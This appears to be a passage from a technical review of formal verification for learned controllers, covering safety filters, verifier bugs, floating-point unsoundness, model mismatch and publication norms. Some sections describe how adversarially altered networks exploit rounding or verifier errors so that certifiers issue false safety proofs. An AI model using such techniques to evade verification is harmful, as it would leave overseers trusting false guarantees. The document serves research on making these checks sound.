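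With a safety filter, the hard part is analyzing the plant rather than the network. Someone has to find a barrier function or a backup controller that works within the actuators' limits, and this becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Kulkarni and colleagues keep the problem small by describing the humanoid with three variables, two for position and one for heading, and leaving the legs to a separate controller. The proof therefore covers collisions with mapped obstacles but not falls.

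### Safe without doing the job

A filter that always commanded a speed of zero would satisfy the condition in the wall example. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a similar outcome with an untrained network steering a drone through mazes. Every flight hit a wall until the filter was added, after which no flight touched a wall but none reached the goal. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real quadrotor with a fixed forward command avoided the obstacles in a hallway but ended up hovering in a dead end.

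The same can happen with a capable network. In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, a humanoid guided by Claude reached the target object in four of five runs without the barrier condition, though it often collided. With the condition, it failed to reach the object in all five runs. Their filter also cannot correct a wrong goal, so if the model misunderstands an instruction, the robot walks safely to the wrong place. Corsi and colleagues note that their shield cannot enforce rules that depend on recognising objects, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

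A safety filter with a poorly chosen condition can interfere with a network's own safe behaviour. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied drones keeping apart with degraded satellite navigation, and found that correcting the network's inputs worked better than filtering its commands. The filter's hand-designed barrier condition considered only distance and closing speed over a single step, so it intervened in harmless encounters and disrupted avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps.

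A controller that keeps learning in flight may also try to compensate for the filter. According to *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), this can make the aircraft less stable. The paper's method prevents this by including the filter's corrections in the reference from which the controller learns. Training with the filter can also help. In the maze experiments, a network trained this way kept enough forward acceleration to continue after the filter's corrections. When the researchers added the filter only after training, one drone stopped partway, although another completed its route.

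## Errors in the verifier, the arithmetic and published proofs

The proofs described so far assume that the verifier's code is correct and that networks calculate with exact real numbers. If either assumption fails, a verifier can return "verified" for a false property, even when the model and the specification are right. Comparing tools does not always reveal the error, because one tool may report a proof of a property that no other tool can settle.

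At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "verified" for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no entrant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a set of test questions with known answers. Each question is whether a small network gives the same class throughout a box around some input. They chose a random point near the edge of the box and trained the network to give a wrong class there, so the correct answer is no. During training they also repeatedly attacked the network and corrected the other errors they found, which made the planted counterexample hard to find. The hidden spike in the cart's controller is a one-dimensional version of such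 a counterexample.

One study of verifiers planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 networks and kept the 206 that were not found by strong attacks, including one that took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. A verifier that returns "verified" for any of these 206 cases is wrong, because each has a known counterexample.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
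| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits | two with average pooling | error in a shared library, since repaired |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits | the same two | the same error, since repaired |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with a smooth activation function (tanh), two vision transformers | unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | – | – |
| PyRAT | none | – | – |

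α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of values with its average, and the library assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends. When that was not the case, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers repaired the error with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but they have not identified the cause.

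Fully connected controllers like the cart's have no average-pooling layers, so this error does not affect proofs about them. The clean results for PyRAT and the newer Marabou are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither tool supports transformers and each was tested on only 186 of the questions. PyRAT also proved less in general, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. On one group of networks, it proved 25 per cent of the ordinary questions, compared with 45 per cent for α,β-CROWN.

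### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common format float32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and float64 keeps 53. In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

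Every neuron adds up many products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once. On parallel hardware, it can also vary from run to run.

Float32 rounding is harmless for the cart because it changes the command by less than one ten-millionth, while the next state stays 0.5 away from the limits of the safe set. But if the sensor error may reach exactly 5/7, the proof has no margin, and the smallest rounding error could take the cart out of the set.

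Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and still miss outputs of the deployed one. Their theorem concerns interval arithmetic that rounds every bound outwards, applied to a plain sum. The resulting interval always contains the exact sum, but if the hardware may add the numbers in any order, then for some inputs the interval misses a result that the hardware can produce. In the example above, a verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1, while hardware that adds in the first order gets 0. Sorting the numbers by size first does not always prevent this. The theorem also covers linear bounds such as those of α,β-CROWN, because on a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

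Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the calculation. One altered network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly in batches of ten but 0.1 per cent when it processed them one at a time, on the same graphics processor and with the same software. They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four tests with such networks. Every configuration failed at least two tests by certifying images that a deployed network could misclassify.

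An adversary built these networks, and the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces anything similar. The hardest test is also partly hypothetical, since none of the environments Szász and colleagues tried used the order of operations that triggers the bad behaviour. Still, when a network comes from an untrusted source, a valid proof about the real-valued network does not rule out a hidden fault in the deployed one. If the order of operations, precision and rounding rules are fixed and known, a verifier that follows them exactly is sound for the deployed network too.

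### Quantised networks

Small processors often run quantised networks, in which every weight and value is a multiple of a fixed step. Sums of such numbers are exact in any order if none grows too large to store. Each rounding changes a value by at most half a step. Szász and colleagues mention this arithmetic as a way to get proofs that hold for deployed networks.

The proof then has to be about the quantised network, which may lack some of the original's properties. Suppose the cart's processor stores the weight 0.7 as 11/16, or 0.6875, and rounds each command to the nearest sixteenth. The next state is 0.5125x plus an error of up to 1/32, so |x| ≤ 1 is still forward invariant. But when |x| is below about 0.045, the command rounds to zero and the cart drifts outwards. The original controller provably brings the cart to its mark, but the quantised one only brings it to within about 0.064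 of it.

### A Lipschitz bound of zero

Rounding can also corrupt the verifier's own calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that has one input, x, and two outputs, wx and −wx. The weight w is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that float32 stores at full precision. The network chooses the first class for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, so near x = 0 a tiny change in the input is enough to change the class.

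The difference between the two outputs is 2wx, so its Lipschitz constant is 2w. A certifier published by Leino and colleagues in 2021 computed a bound of 0, probably because it squares the weights and w² is far below the smallest positive number float32 can store. With that bound, it certified every output against input changes of any size.

Weights this small are unrealistic, but Tobler and colleagues found two programming errors in the same certifier that also affect larger networks. The first made the certifier underestimate Lipschitz constants when a layer has small weights. They exploited this by rescaling the layers of an ordinary digit classifier while leaving its true Lipschitz constants almost unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent on 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the certified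 images. The second error made the certifier certify any output whose class scores are all equal, although the slightest change can then decide the class. Tobler and colleagues reported both errors to the developers.

The method itself was also unsuitable for a proof. It used power iteration to estimate how far each layer can stretch a vector. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

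### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Their certifier uses exact fractions and approaches the stretching factors from above. For the toy network, its bound is about 7 × 10⁻¹², which is far too large but safe.

On three image classifiers, the verified certifier certified almost as many test images as the unverified one, with a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points. But it needed more computing time. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the classifier of handwritten digits and 19 hours for the one trained on CIFAR-10. The verified certifier works only on fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

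Users still have to trust Dafny and the formal definition of robustness, which treats the network as a function on real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this assumption can make the verified certifier's answers false for a deployed network. For each of the three classifiers, Murray found inputs that the certifier reports as robust even though the network, running in float32, classifies another input within the certified distance differently. These distances are between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances used in practice, 0.14 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found no false certificates.

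Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 of the certificates issued for the three classifiers, up to 7.9 per cent. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

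A larger Lipschitz constant would not correct the error, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts a separate allowance. The certifier accepts an input only if

M − L·ε − E > 0

for every competing class. M is the margin between the two scores, L bounds how steeply that margin can change, and E bounds the effect of rounding at the input and at every other point within distance ε. The table shows the share of test cases certified for networks running in float32. For the last column, Murray tightened E by also running each network in float64 and measuring its values.

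| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
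| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The correction lowers the certified share only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where the share falls by 27 percentage points. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to ε, since large inputs cause large rounding errors and a small ε leaves little margin for them. Network size does not explain it, because the 62-class network has the same architecture and loses only about one point. Proofs about controllers usually cover regions about as large as the states themselves, which suggests that the correction would affect them little, but Murray tested only classifiers.

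The number format matters more than the task. In float64 the correction loses no certified inputs, while in float16, a format with 11 significant binary digits, the method certifies none. The way a verifier accounts for rounding also makes a large difference. ERAN, an older tool that also allows for rounding, reached a certified accuracy of at most 0.02 per cent in its float32 mode on four of the five image classifiers. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Szász and colleagues are more favourable about the tools' own calculations, and count the bounds of the CROWN family as sound for the real-valued network.

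Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that confirms every step of a mathematical proof. Generative AI helped write the proof, but this matters little for its validity because Rocq checks the steps whoever wrote them. Readers need to examine only the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, which Murray audited. The certifier that produced the figures in the table is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and it has no Rocq-checked proof.

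### Barrier functions with corners

A verifier can also run without error and check the wrong condition. The barrier condition for continuous motion uses the derivative of the barrier function, but a ReLU network has sharp corners where no derivative exists. These points occupy no volume, so it is tempting to ignore them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which this leads to a false certificate. The plant is

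rate of x₁ = x₁ + u, rate of x₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

and the barrier function is b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU neurons can represent exactly. The set where b ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the centre.

A strong enough push to the left on the diamond's upper right edge, or to the right on its upper left edge, keeps b from falling. At every boundary point where b has a derivative, some command therefore satisfies the barrier condition. But b has no derivative at the top corner, (0, 1). The command moves the state only sideways, and x₂ rises there at a rate of 5 whatever the command is, so the state leaves the diamond. The same happens from any state in the diamond with x₂ above 0.2, because x₂ keeps rising until the state is outside.

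Zhang and colleagues derived an exact condition that also covers the corners. Their verifier divides the boundary of the safe set into pieces on which the network is linear, then checks every piece and every place where pieces meet. Verification took just under four hours for a spacecraft with six state variables and a barrier network with three layers of 32 neurons.

In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that some earlier verification methods assign the ReLU a derivative at its corner, which they say lacks mathematical rigour. They also found that the 2023 method relies on a numerical solver to find the true minimum of nonlinear functions, and such solvers often stop at a value that is not the lowest. Their method checks far fewer pieces and, for nonlinear plants, uses an SMT solver for the final proof. In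 tests on 24 certificates for four systems, their method proved 17 and refuted seven. The 2023 method confirmed five and, for the rest, returned "unknown" or ran out of memory.

This is evidence that flawed checks could have passed false barrier certificates, but neither paper traces such an error to a particular certificate in earlier work. The failures Zhang and colleagues report came from two of their own networks, whose training they had stopped after three and five rounds. The seven certificates that Ren and colleagues refuted were also test cases.

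### Proofs that a small program can check

Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which rules out verifying most full-scale verifiers. A verifier can instead print its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. The proof that the cart's next state never exceeds 1 needs one line for each combination of active neurons.

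| First neuron | Second neuron | Next state | Known fact | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.5x | x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| off | on | 0.5x | x ≤ 0 | 0.5 | at most 0 |
| on | on | −0.2x | −x ≤ 0 | 0.2 | at most 0 |
| off | off | 1.2x | x ≤ 0 | 1.2 | at most 0 |

The checker confirms that the four lines cover every combination and repeats four multiplications in exact fractions. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so the checker will reject any false proof that results from an error in the verifier's search.

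Users still have to trust the checker and the translation of the plant, the network and the property into inequalities. If a verifier mistranslates an average-pooling layer and the checker relies on the same translation, the checker will confirm a proof about the wrong network. The inequalities also assume exact real arithmetic, so the proof does not cover rounding errors in the deployed network unless the inequalities include an allowance for them. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing methods for producing such proofs are tied to a particular verifier and cannot check the answers of most others.

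### A second verifier

Running a second verifier is easier, but it can expose only errors that the two tools do not share. The average-pooling error affected both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT because they relied on the same library. With one way of splitting, both returned "verified" for the same ten false properties. PyRAT returned neither a proof nor a counterexample for those ten, which would have given a user a reason for caution but no evidence of an error.

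Checking a result with a second verifier is most useful when that verifier has separate code for computing bounds and is strong enough to prove or refute the property. Even then, both verifiers may assume exact arithmetic. Searching for counterexamples by running the deployed network on its actual hardware avoids that assumption but cannot replace the proof.

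## When the model, the operating conditions or the specification is wrong

Every proof so far has relied on an equation for the plant, such as 1.2x + u for the cart. To see what happens when that equation is wrong, replace 1.2 with a coefficient a. With the same controller, the closed loop is then

next state = (a − 0.7)x.

For a = 1.2, the distance from the mark halves at every step. If the real cart has a = 1.8, the distance grows by 10 per cent at every step, and a cart that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set |x| ≤ 1 on the first step. The proof is correct for a = 1.2 but does not apply to this cart. A verifier cannot detect the mismatch because it works only from the equation.

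Engineers call this difference between the equation and the machine "model mismatch". It can exist from the start or arise later when operating conditions change, for example when a drone picks up a payload.

### Proofs for a range of plants

A robust certificate covers every plant in a stated set. For the cart, the verifier can treat a as an extra input that ranges from 0.9 to 1.5. If x lies between 0 and 1, then ax lies between 0.9x and 1.5x, so the next state lies between 0.2x and 0.8x. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed. The distance therefore shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, whatever the true value of a in that range.

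The proof holds even if a changes from step to step, because the same Lyapunov function, |x|, falls for every value in the range. Separate proofs for each plant would not guarantee this. Suppose one plant turns the state (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x₁). Either plant on its own brings the state to zero within two steps. But if the machine alternates between them, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), doubling at every step.

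In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021), Dawson, Qin and colleagues train a single network to serve as both Lyapunov and barrier function for a set of plants. They assume the uncertain parameters enter the plant's equations linearly. For a given state and command, the function's rate of change then depends linearly on these parameters, so it is largest at a corner of their range, and with two uncertain parameters it is enough to check four corners.

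Dawson and colleagues' theorem is sound, but their trained network does not fully meet its conditions. They trained the network to meet them at sampled states and acknowledge that it fails to do so at a sparse set of others. On a simulated planar drone, the controller stayed safe in 83 per cent of tests, compared with 53 per cent for the better of two versions of a robust predictive controller.

A wider range of plants also leaves a smaller certified region. Suppose again that the cart's motor can push with at most 0.7. Beyond |x| = 1 the controller pushes as hard as it can, and the cart approaches its mark only if |x| is below 0.7/(a − 1). The proof has to use the largest a in the range, which gives the smallest bound.

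| Range of a | Cart provably returns from distances below |
|---|---|
| exactly 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 2.33 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.17 |
| 0.7 to 1.7 | no region |

The region disappears suddenly at a = 1.7, where every state with |x| ≤ 1 stays where it is, so no proof can show that this controller converges over a range of a that includes 1.7. A different controller might still converge over such a range. With a stronger motor and a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.7, the closed loop is (a − 1.2)x, which converges for every a between 0.2 and 2.2.

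### Estimating the model error from data

Engineers often don't know a range for a, or even which term of the equation is wrong. They can then treat the whole model error as a disturbance d, making the next state 1.2x + u + d. The cart stays within |x| ≤ 1 if |d| never exceeds 0.5. If the true coefficient is 1.5, then d = 0.3x. With a constant bound of 0.3 on |d|, engineers can prove only that the cart approaches the range |x| ≤ 0.6. They can prove that it converges to its mark if they use the bound 0.3|x| instead.

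Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a varying bound of this kind. They compare a simple model with a detailed simulator that includes random noise:

1. Choose sample states so that every state in the region lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. For each sample state and each available command, simulate one step many times and average the results.
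3. Fit a function that is at least as large as the difference between this average and the model's prediction, plus an allowance for the limited number of runs. Make its maximum as small as possible.
4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples, equal to ε times a bound on how steeply the functions involved can change.

The last allowance can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the cart's true coefficient is 1.5 and there is no noise. The steepness is 1.2 for the model, 1.5 for the real cart and 0.3 for the error bound, or 3.0 in total. With samples 0.1 apart, ε is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.15. The error bound at x = 1 is then 0.45, which is just small enough to prove that |x| ≤ 1 is forward invariant. With samples 0.2 apart, the bound for the same cart rises to 0.6 and the proof fails.

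Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller for a small wheeled robot, designed with an earlier method that left out the simulator's noise. They simulated it 1,000 times from the same starting state, and the robot collided in 44 runs.

The new bound also has gaps. It limits the error of the average next state, so a single step can deviate by more. The probability in its proof applies to one state and command at a time, but a run passes through many. The bound also requires a value for the steepness, and an estimate from data can be too low. The method measures the distance from the model to a simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume closely matches reality.

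### Learned plant models

If nobody has an equation for the plant, engineers can train a second network to predict its motion and use that network in the proof. Verifiers can handle such networks, as they do with the learned drone model in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark. Dawson and colleagues' drone model also includes a network, which predicts ground effect, the change in lift close to the ground. The controller was safe in all their simulations of this drone. But a simulation that uses the learned network as the plant cannot reveal errors in that network.

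*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes the closed loop directly from recorded data. In its numerical example, a neural network keeps a levitated iron ball at a set height. The SMT solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region it checked, and a separate calculation with a linear approximation covered the immediate neighbourhood of the target. The proof is complete for the loop that the data describe, but extending it to a real ball would require a bound on the difference between that loop and the real one.

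Such a bound must also cover the commands that the controller will use. Suppose that engineers record the cart only with pushes of up to 0.5, the most its motor can deliver. The learned model extrapolates to a push of 0.7. From x = 3, it predicts a next state of 1.2 × 3 − 0.7 = 2.9, which would bring the cart back towards zero. The real motor still delivers only 0.5, so the cart moves to 3.1 and never comes back. Training can make this problem worse, because it favours the commands with the best predicted results, including those that work less well on the real cart.

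Certificates learned without a model have the same difficulty. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) fits a Lyapunov function V to recorded runs of a robot and tolerates some violations to allow for noise. The recordings contain no data on states the robot did not visit. The stated condition is also too weak. It requires only that V rise no faster than some positive constant, so V could rise forever and the robot could drift arbitrarily far from its path.

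### Certified controllers on real machines

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tests a certificate on hardware under a large mismatch between the model and the real flight conditions. A 38-gram quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight past two obstacles, staying more than 1 metre horizontally from the centre of each, while three fans blew air across the course at 7.6 metres per second. The safety filter's equation ignores wind and treats the drone as a point whose acceleration follows the command exactly.

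The method corrects this equation in flight. A network learns the difference between the predicted and measured motion, and conformal prediction uses roughly the last second of data to estimate how wrong the network may still be. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for every model error within this estimate. The filter issues commands 100 times a second, while the error estimate updates ten times a second and the network updates twice a second.

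The researchers flew each controller five times. The table shows the share of time the drone spent inside the 1-metre limit and its average distance from the edge of the forbidden zone.

| Treatment of the wind | Time inside the limit | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only the size of the error | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adapts a model of fixed form (two versions) | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Learns in flight, after at least 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
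| Learns in flight, after at least 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained on one earlier flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Trained on two earlier flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Pan and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees safety at all time", with a stated probability, and that the versions trained in advance preserved safety throughout. Their figures, however, show small violations by every learned version. A violation rate of 1.43 per cent is about two seconds of a 150-second flight. The learned versions still did far better than the controllers with a model of fixed form, but the most cautious controller had the fewest violations.

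The violations do not contradict the theorem, because the error estimate is only supposed to hold 90 per cent of the time and the filter relies on it 100 times a second. The hardware tests also used a tighter estimate than the theorem provides, one that treats noisy acceleration measurements as exact. Even five flights without a violation would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 45 per cent of flights fail.

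Simulations show why the researchers preferred the tighter estimate. A robot tried to follow a circle inside a sphere with a radius of 3 metres, which it was not allowed to enter, while a changing force disturbed its motion. On average, it stayed 0.36 metres outside the sphere with the tighter estimate and 2.62 metres outside with the theorem's bound. It never entered the sphere in ten runs with either. However, the true error was outside the tighter estimate 36 per cent of the time, so the estimate alone does not explain why the robot stayed out of the sphere.

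In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a network to recover from a larger set of states, which gives it more room for error. They start with a region that a Lyapunov function certifies for a linear model, then enlarge it in stages, retraining the network and testing it on random simulated runs each time. For a pole on a cart, the final region is six times as large as a mathematically certified one, and for a quadrotor it is 224 times as large. The larger regions have a weaker guarantee, which allows a small share of runs to fail and applies only to the simulator.

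The researchers also ran these networks on a real pole and a real quadrotor, with and without strong disturbances. They report that the networks outperformed conventional and learned alternatives, and that networks from the last stage of training transferred better than those from the first. This suggests that the size of the tested region is a useful measure of how much mismatch a controller can tolerate. But every controller in the hardware tests had passed either a mathematical or a statistical check, so the experiments compare different certificates and cannot show whether certified controllers are safer than uncertified ones.

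A statistical certificate from a simulator is certainly no assurance of success on hardware, as the crashes in Cao and colleagues' drone tests showed.

### What the specification leaves out

Even when the model is accurate, a proof can fail to protect anyone if the specification omits a hazard. Suppose someone puts a box at x = 0.3. The cart's proof still holds, because the specification includes only the limits at ±1, but a cart that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.4 and then hits the box. Similarly, the certificate for Pan and colleagues' drone covers two obstacles at known positions, and its proof would still hold if a third stood in the middle of the course.

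A specification can cover unlisted obstacles by making a claim about all obstacles of some kind, just as a robust certificate covers all values of a. It might require that the machine never hit a stationary object at least 10 centimetres wide. The proof must then assume that the sensors let the controller detect every such object. That assumption failed for Kulkarni and colleagues' four-legged robot, whose collisions were mostly with objects missing from its map.

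Missing requirements are harder to find than errors in a model. An engineer can compare a predicted motion with a measured one, but no measurement shows that a requirement is missing. Sometimes people find the gap only by checking a broader property, as when Bak and Tran looked for collisions in a system whose networks had passed many narrower checks.

### Cameras and instructions

When a controller steers by camera, the machine's next state depends on the light, the weather and every object in view, as well as on its current state. To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, a verifier would need a formula that separates pictures with pedestrians from pictures without them. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train networks for the task. MIT AeroAstro's *Certified Learning for Control*, a research group's web page, lists image-based controllers among the field's open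 questions, along with how much a designer needs to know about the plant to construct a certificate.

Instructions in ordinary language raise a similar problem. Suppose someone tells a robot to take a full cup from the table to the sink. Engineers can express some requirements in numbers, such as keeping 30 centimetres from everything on the map and tilting the cup by no more than 10 degrees. But the robot also has to recognise the right cup and put it somewhere sensible given what the person meant.

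Attempts to certify such robots in 2026 concentrated on the requirements that engineers can express in numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues' barrier condition and Corsi and colleagues' small verified network both concern distances from obstacles. These guarantees cover part of the robot's behaviour, but not whether it does what it was told.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs of this kind to powerful AI systems in general. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model corresponds to the plant's equation in a proof about a controller. The specification may limit the probability of harm instead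 of ruling harm out.

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, so any guarantee about the physical world will cover only a rough approximation of it, and only for a short time. The hardware tests support the point about approximation. Only measurement can show whether the wind stays within an estimated bound. But a guarantee need not be short-lived. The robust proof for the cart covers all future steps, as long as the coefficient stays between 0.9 and 1.5.

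Another criticism, that a useful model would need impossibly complete data about the starting conditions, identifies a serious problem for prediction but a much smaller one for control. Without the controller, a model with a = 1.2 predicts that a starting distance of 1 grows to 38 after 20 steps, but if the true coefficient is 1.5, the distance grows to more than 3,300. With the controller, the same wrong model predicts a distance close to zero, and the true distance is about 0.01. The controller measures the state again at every step, which keeps the model's errors from accumulating. The only starting condition the proof requires is that the cart begins somewhere in the stated set.

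Defenders of the proposal compare certification to bridge design. Engineers design bridges with simplified models, know where those models apply, and add a margin, and the bridges usually stand for decades. Robust certificates use margins in the same way, but the error bound on a learned controller's model may be based on only a few minutes of flight data, whereas bridge models are based on long experience with the same materials.

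A proof about a controller requires a reliable bound on the error of a simple model, and knowing the fundamental laws of physics does not by itself supply one. Some defenders add that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, but this hardly matters for controllers, because every practical model leaves out most of the world. The fans that disturbed the quadrotor involved no unknown physics, but the filter's equation left out the wind.

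The critics have a stronger case when the surroundings are complicated. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never produces a harmful sequence, a verifier would need a model of what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body. Results on controllers give little reason to expect such a model soon, since the plants in the ARCH-COMP tasks have at most 12 state variables and Kulkarni and colleagues represent a humanoid with three.

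Defenders reply that they would prove something narrower, for example that the machine refuses any sequence without a digital signature from an approved body. This resembles a safety filter, and filters show that the approach can work. But someone still has to decide which sequences are harmful, just as someone has to supply a filter with its map of obstacles.

Probabilistic guarantees are less useful in such cases than they are for drones. A drone that spends 1 per cent of its time too close to an obstacle may be good enough, but a synthesis machine that makes a dangerous virus once in 100 orders is not. If the error bound comes from data, certifying a very low failure rate requires a very large sample.

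The best argument for proof is that attackers look for rare cases that testers missed, such as the spike in the cart's controller, and a proof covers every case in its stated set. Critics answer that an attacker can also exploit differences between the model and the machine. A hostile designer could follow every design rule and still build in a weakness, much as Szász and colleagues built networks to exploit rounding. Both sides are right, so a defender needs both a proof and a search for attacks outside its assumptions.

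The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Critics expect it to speed up proofs well before it improves models of the world. Work on controllers shows progress on both. An AI coding assistant helped write the runner-up entry in the 2026 verification competition, and the quadrotor's network learned within about 35 seconds to predict the wind's effect closely. A learned model still needs an error bound, which requires data from the machine.

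Finally, critics object that a proof about a physical object is hard to check. Anyone with the right software can check the proof for a range of carts, but only a measurement can show that a particular cart belongs to that range, and someone has to repeat the measurement whenever the load or the motor changes. A monitor can do part of this checking by comparing successive states. If the cart's distance from its target shrinks by less than a fifth in one step, a must be above 1.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. For a = 1.6, the alarm comes while the cart is still converging. For a = 1.8 and a start at x = 1, the first measurement that reveals the problem is x = 1.1, which is already outside the safe set.

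## Should a certificate be required for publication?

Conferences and journals decide what evidence a paper about a learned controller needs, and they could require a certificate. Knowing what they ask for now helps in judging whether they should.

### What conferences ask for

Every 2026 submission to the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) should include a limitations section that covers limiting assumptions and failure modes, according to the conference's *Instruction for Authors*. The organisers also strongly encourage authors to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. In the *Instruction for Reviewers*, they describe tests on real hardware as the strongest evidence a reviewer can ask for, followed by credible transfer from simulation to hardware. CoRL also accepts theoretical papers, but a proof about a model would not count as a hardware test.

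NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist on topics such as limitations, reproducibility and the assumptions behind theorems. In 2025, it told reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason for rejection. It encourages authors to submit code, but accepts that reviewers may be unable to run it if it needs a robot. Under its ethics code, printed in its *Main Track Handbook* (2026), researchers should consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure people or cause serious accidents in use.

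For the 2026 meeting of Robotics: Science and Systems, RSS (2025) asked authors to include in the paper itself everything an expert needs to verify its central claims. The 2027 meeting will review papers in two stages, as RSS's *Call for Papers* explains. Reviewers first judge the hypothesis and method, even if experiments are still missing, and then specify what the final paper must contain. They will not reject the final paper for having negative results. Authors who promise code or data and fail to release it may have their paper withdrawn.

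None of these three conferences asks for a proof that a controller is safe. Two conferences closer to control theory would have to change their procedures to enforce such a requirement. L4DC, a conference on learning and control, lets authors put long proofs in a supplement but bases its decisions on the ten-page paper alone. The other, CDC, accepts only PDFs of up to 2 megabytes, so authors would have to submit proof files some other way.

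Conferences on verification come closer to checking proofs. Many run an artifact evaluation, in which volunteers use the authors' software to reproduce the results in a paper. FM's *Call for Artifact Evaluation*, from a conference on formal methods, lists machine-checkable proofs among the materials authors can submit. HSCC's *Call for Papers*, from a conference on the verification and control of physical systems, encourages authors to take part after acceptance. Authors have to take part or justify not doing so to be eligible for the best-paper award.

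Only some verification conferences have required artifacts. Under SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* rules for 2026, a full paper about a software tool can be accepted only if evaluators find that the tool works. CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* rules were similar for tool papers in 2025, but in 2026 CAV made artifacts voluntary for all papers and stopped using the evaluation in its decisions.

These evaluations check whether other people can repeat a result, so a controller that crashes in every run could pass if others can reproduce the crashes.

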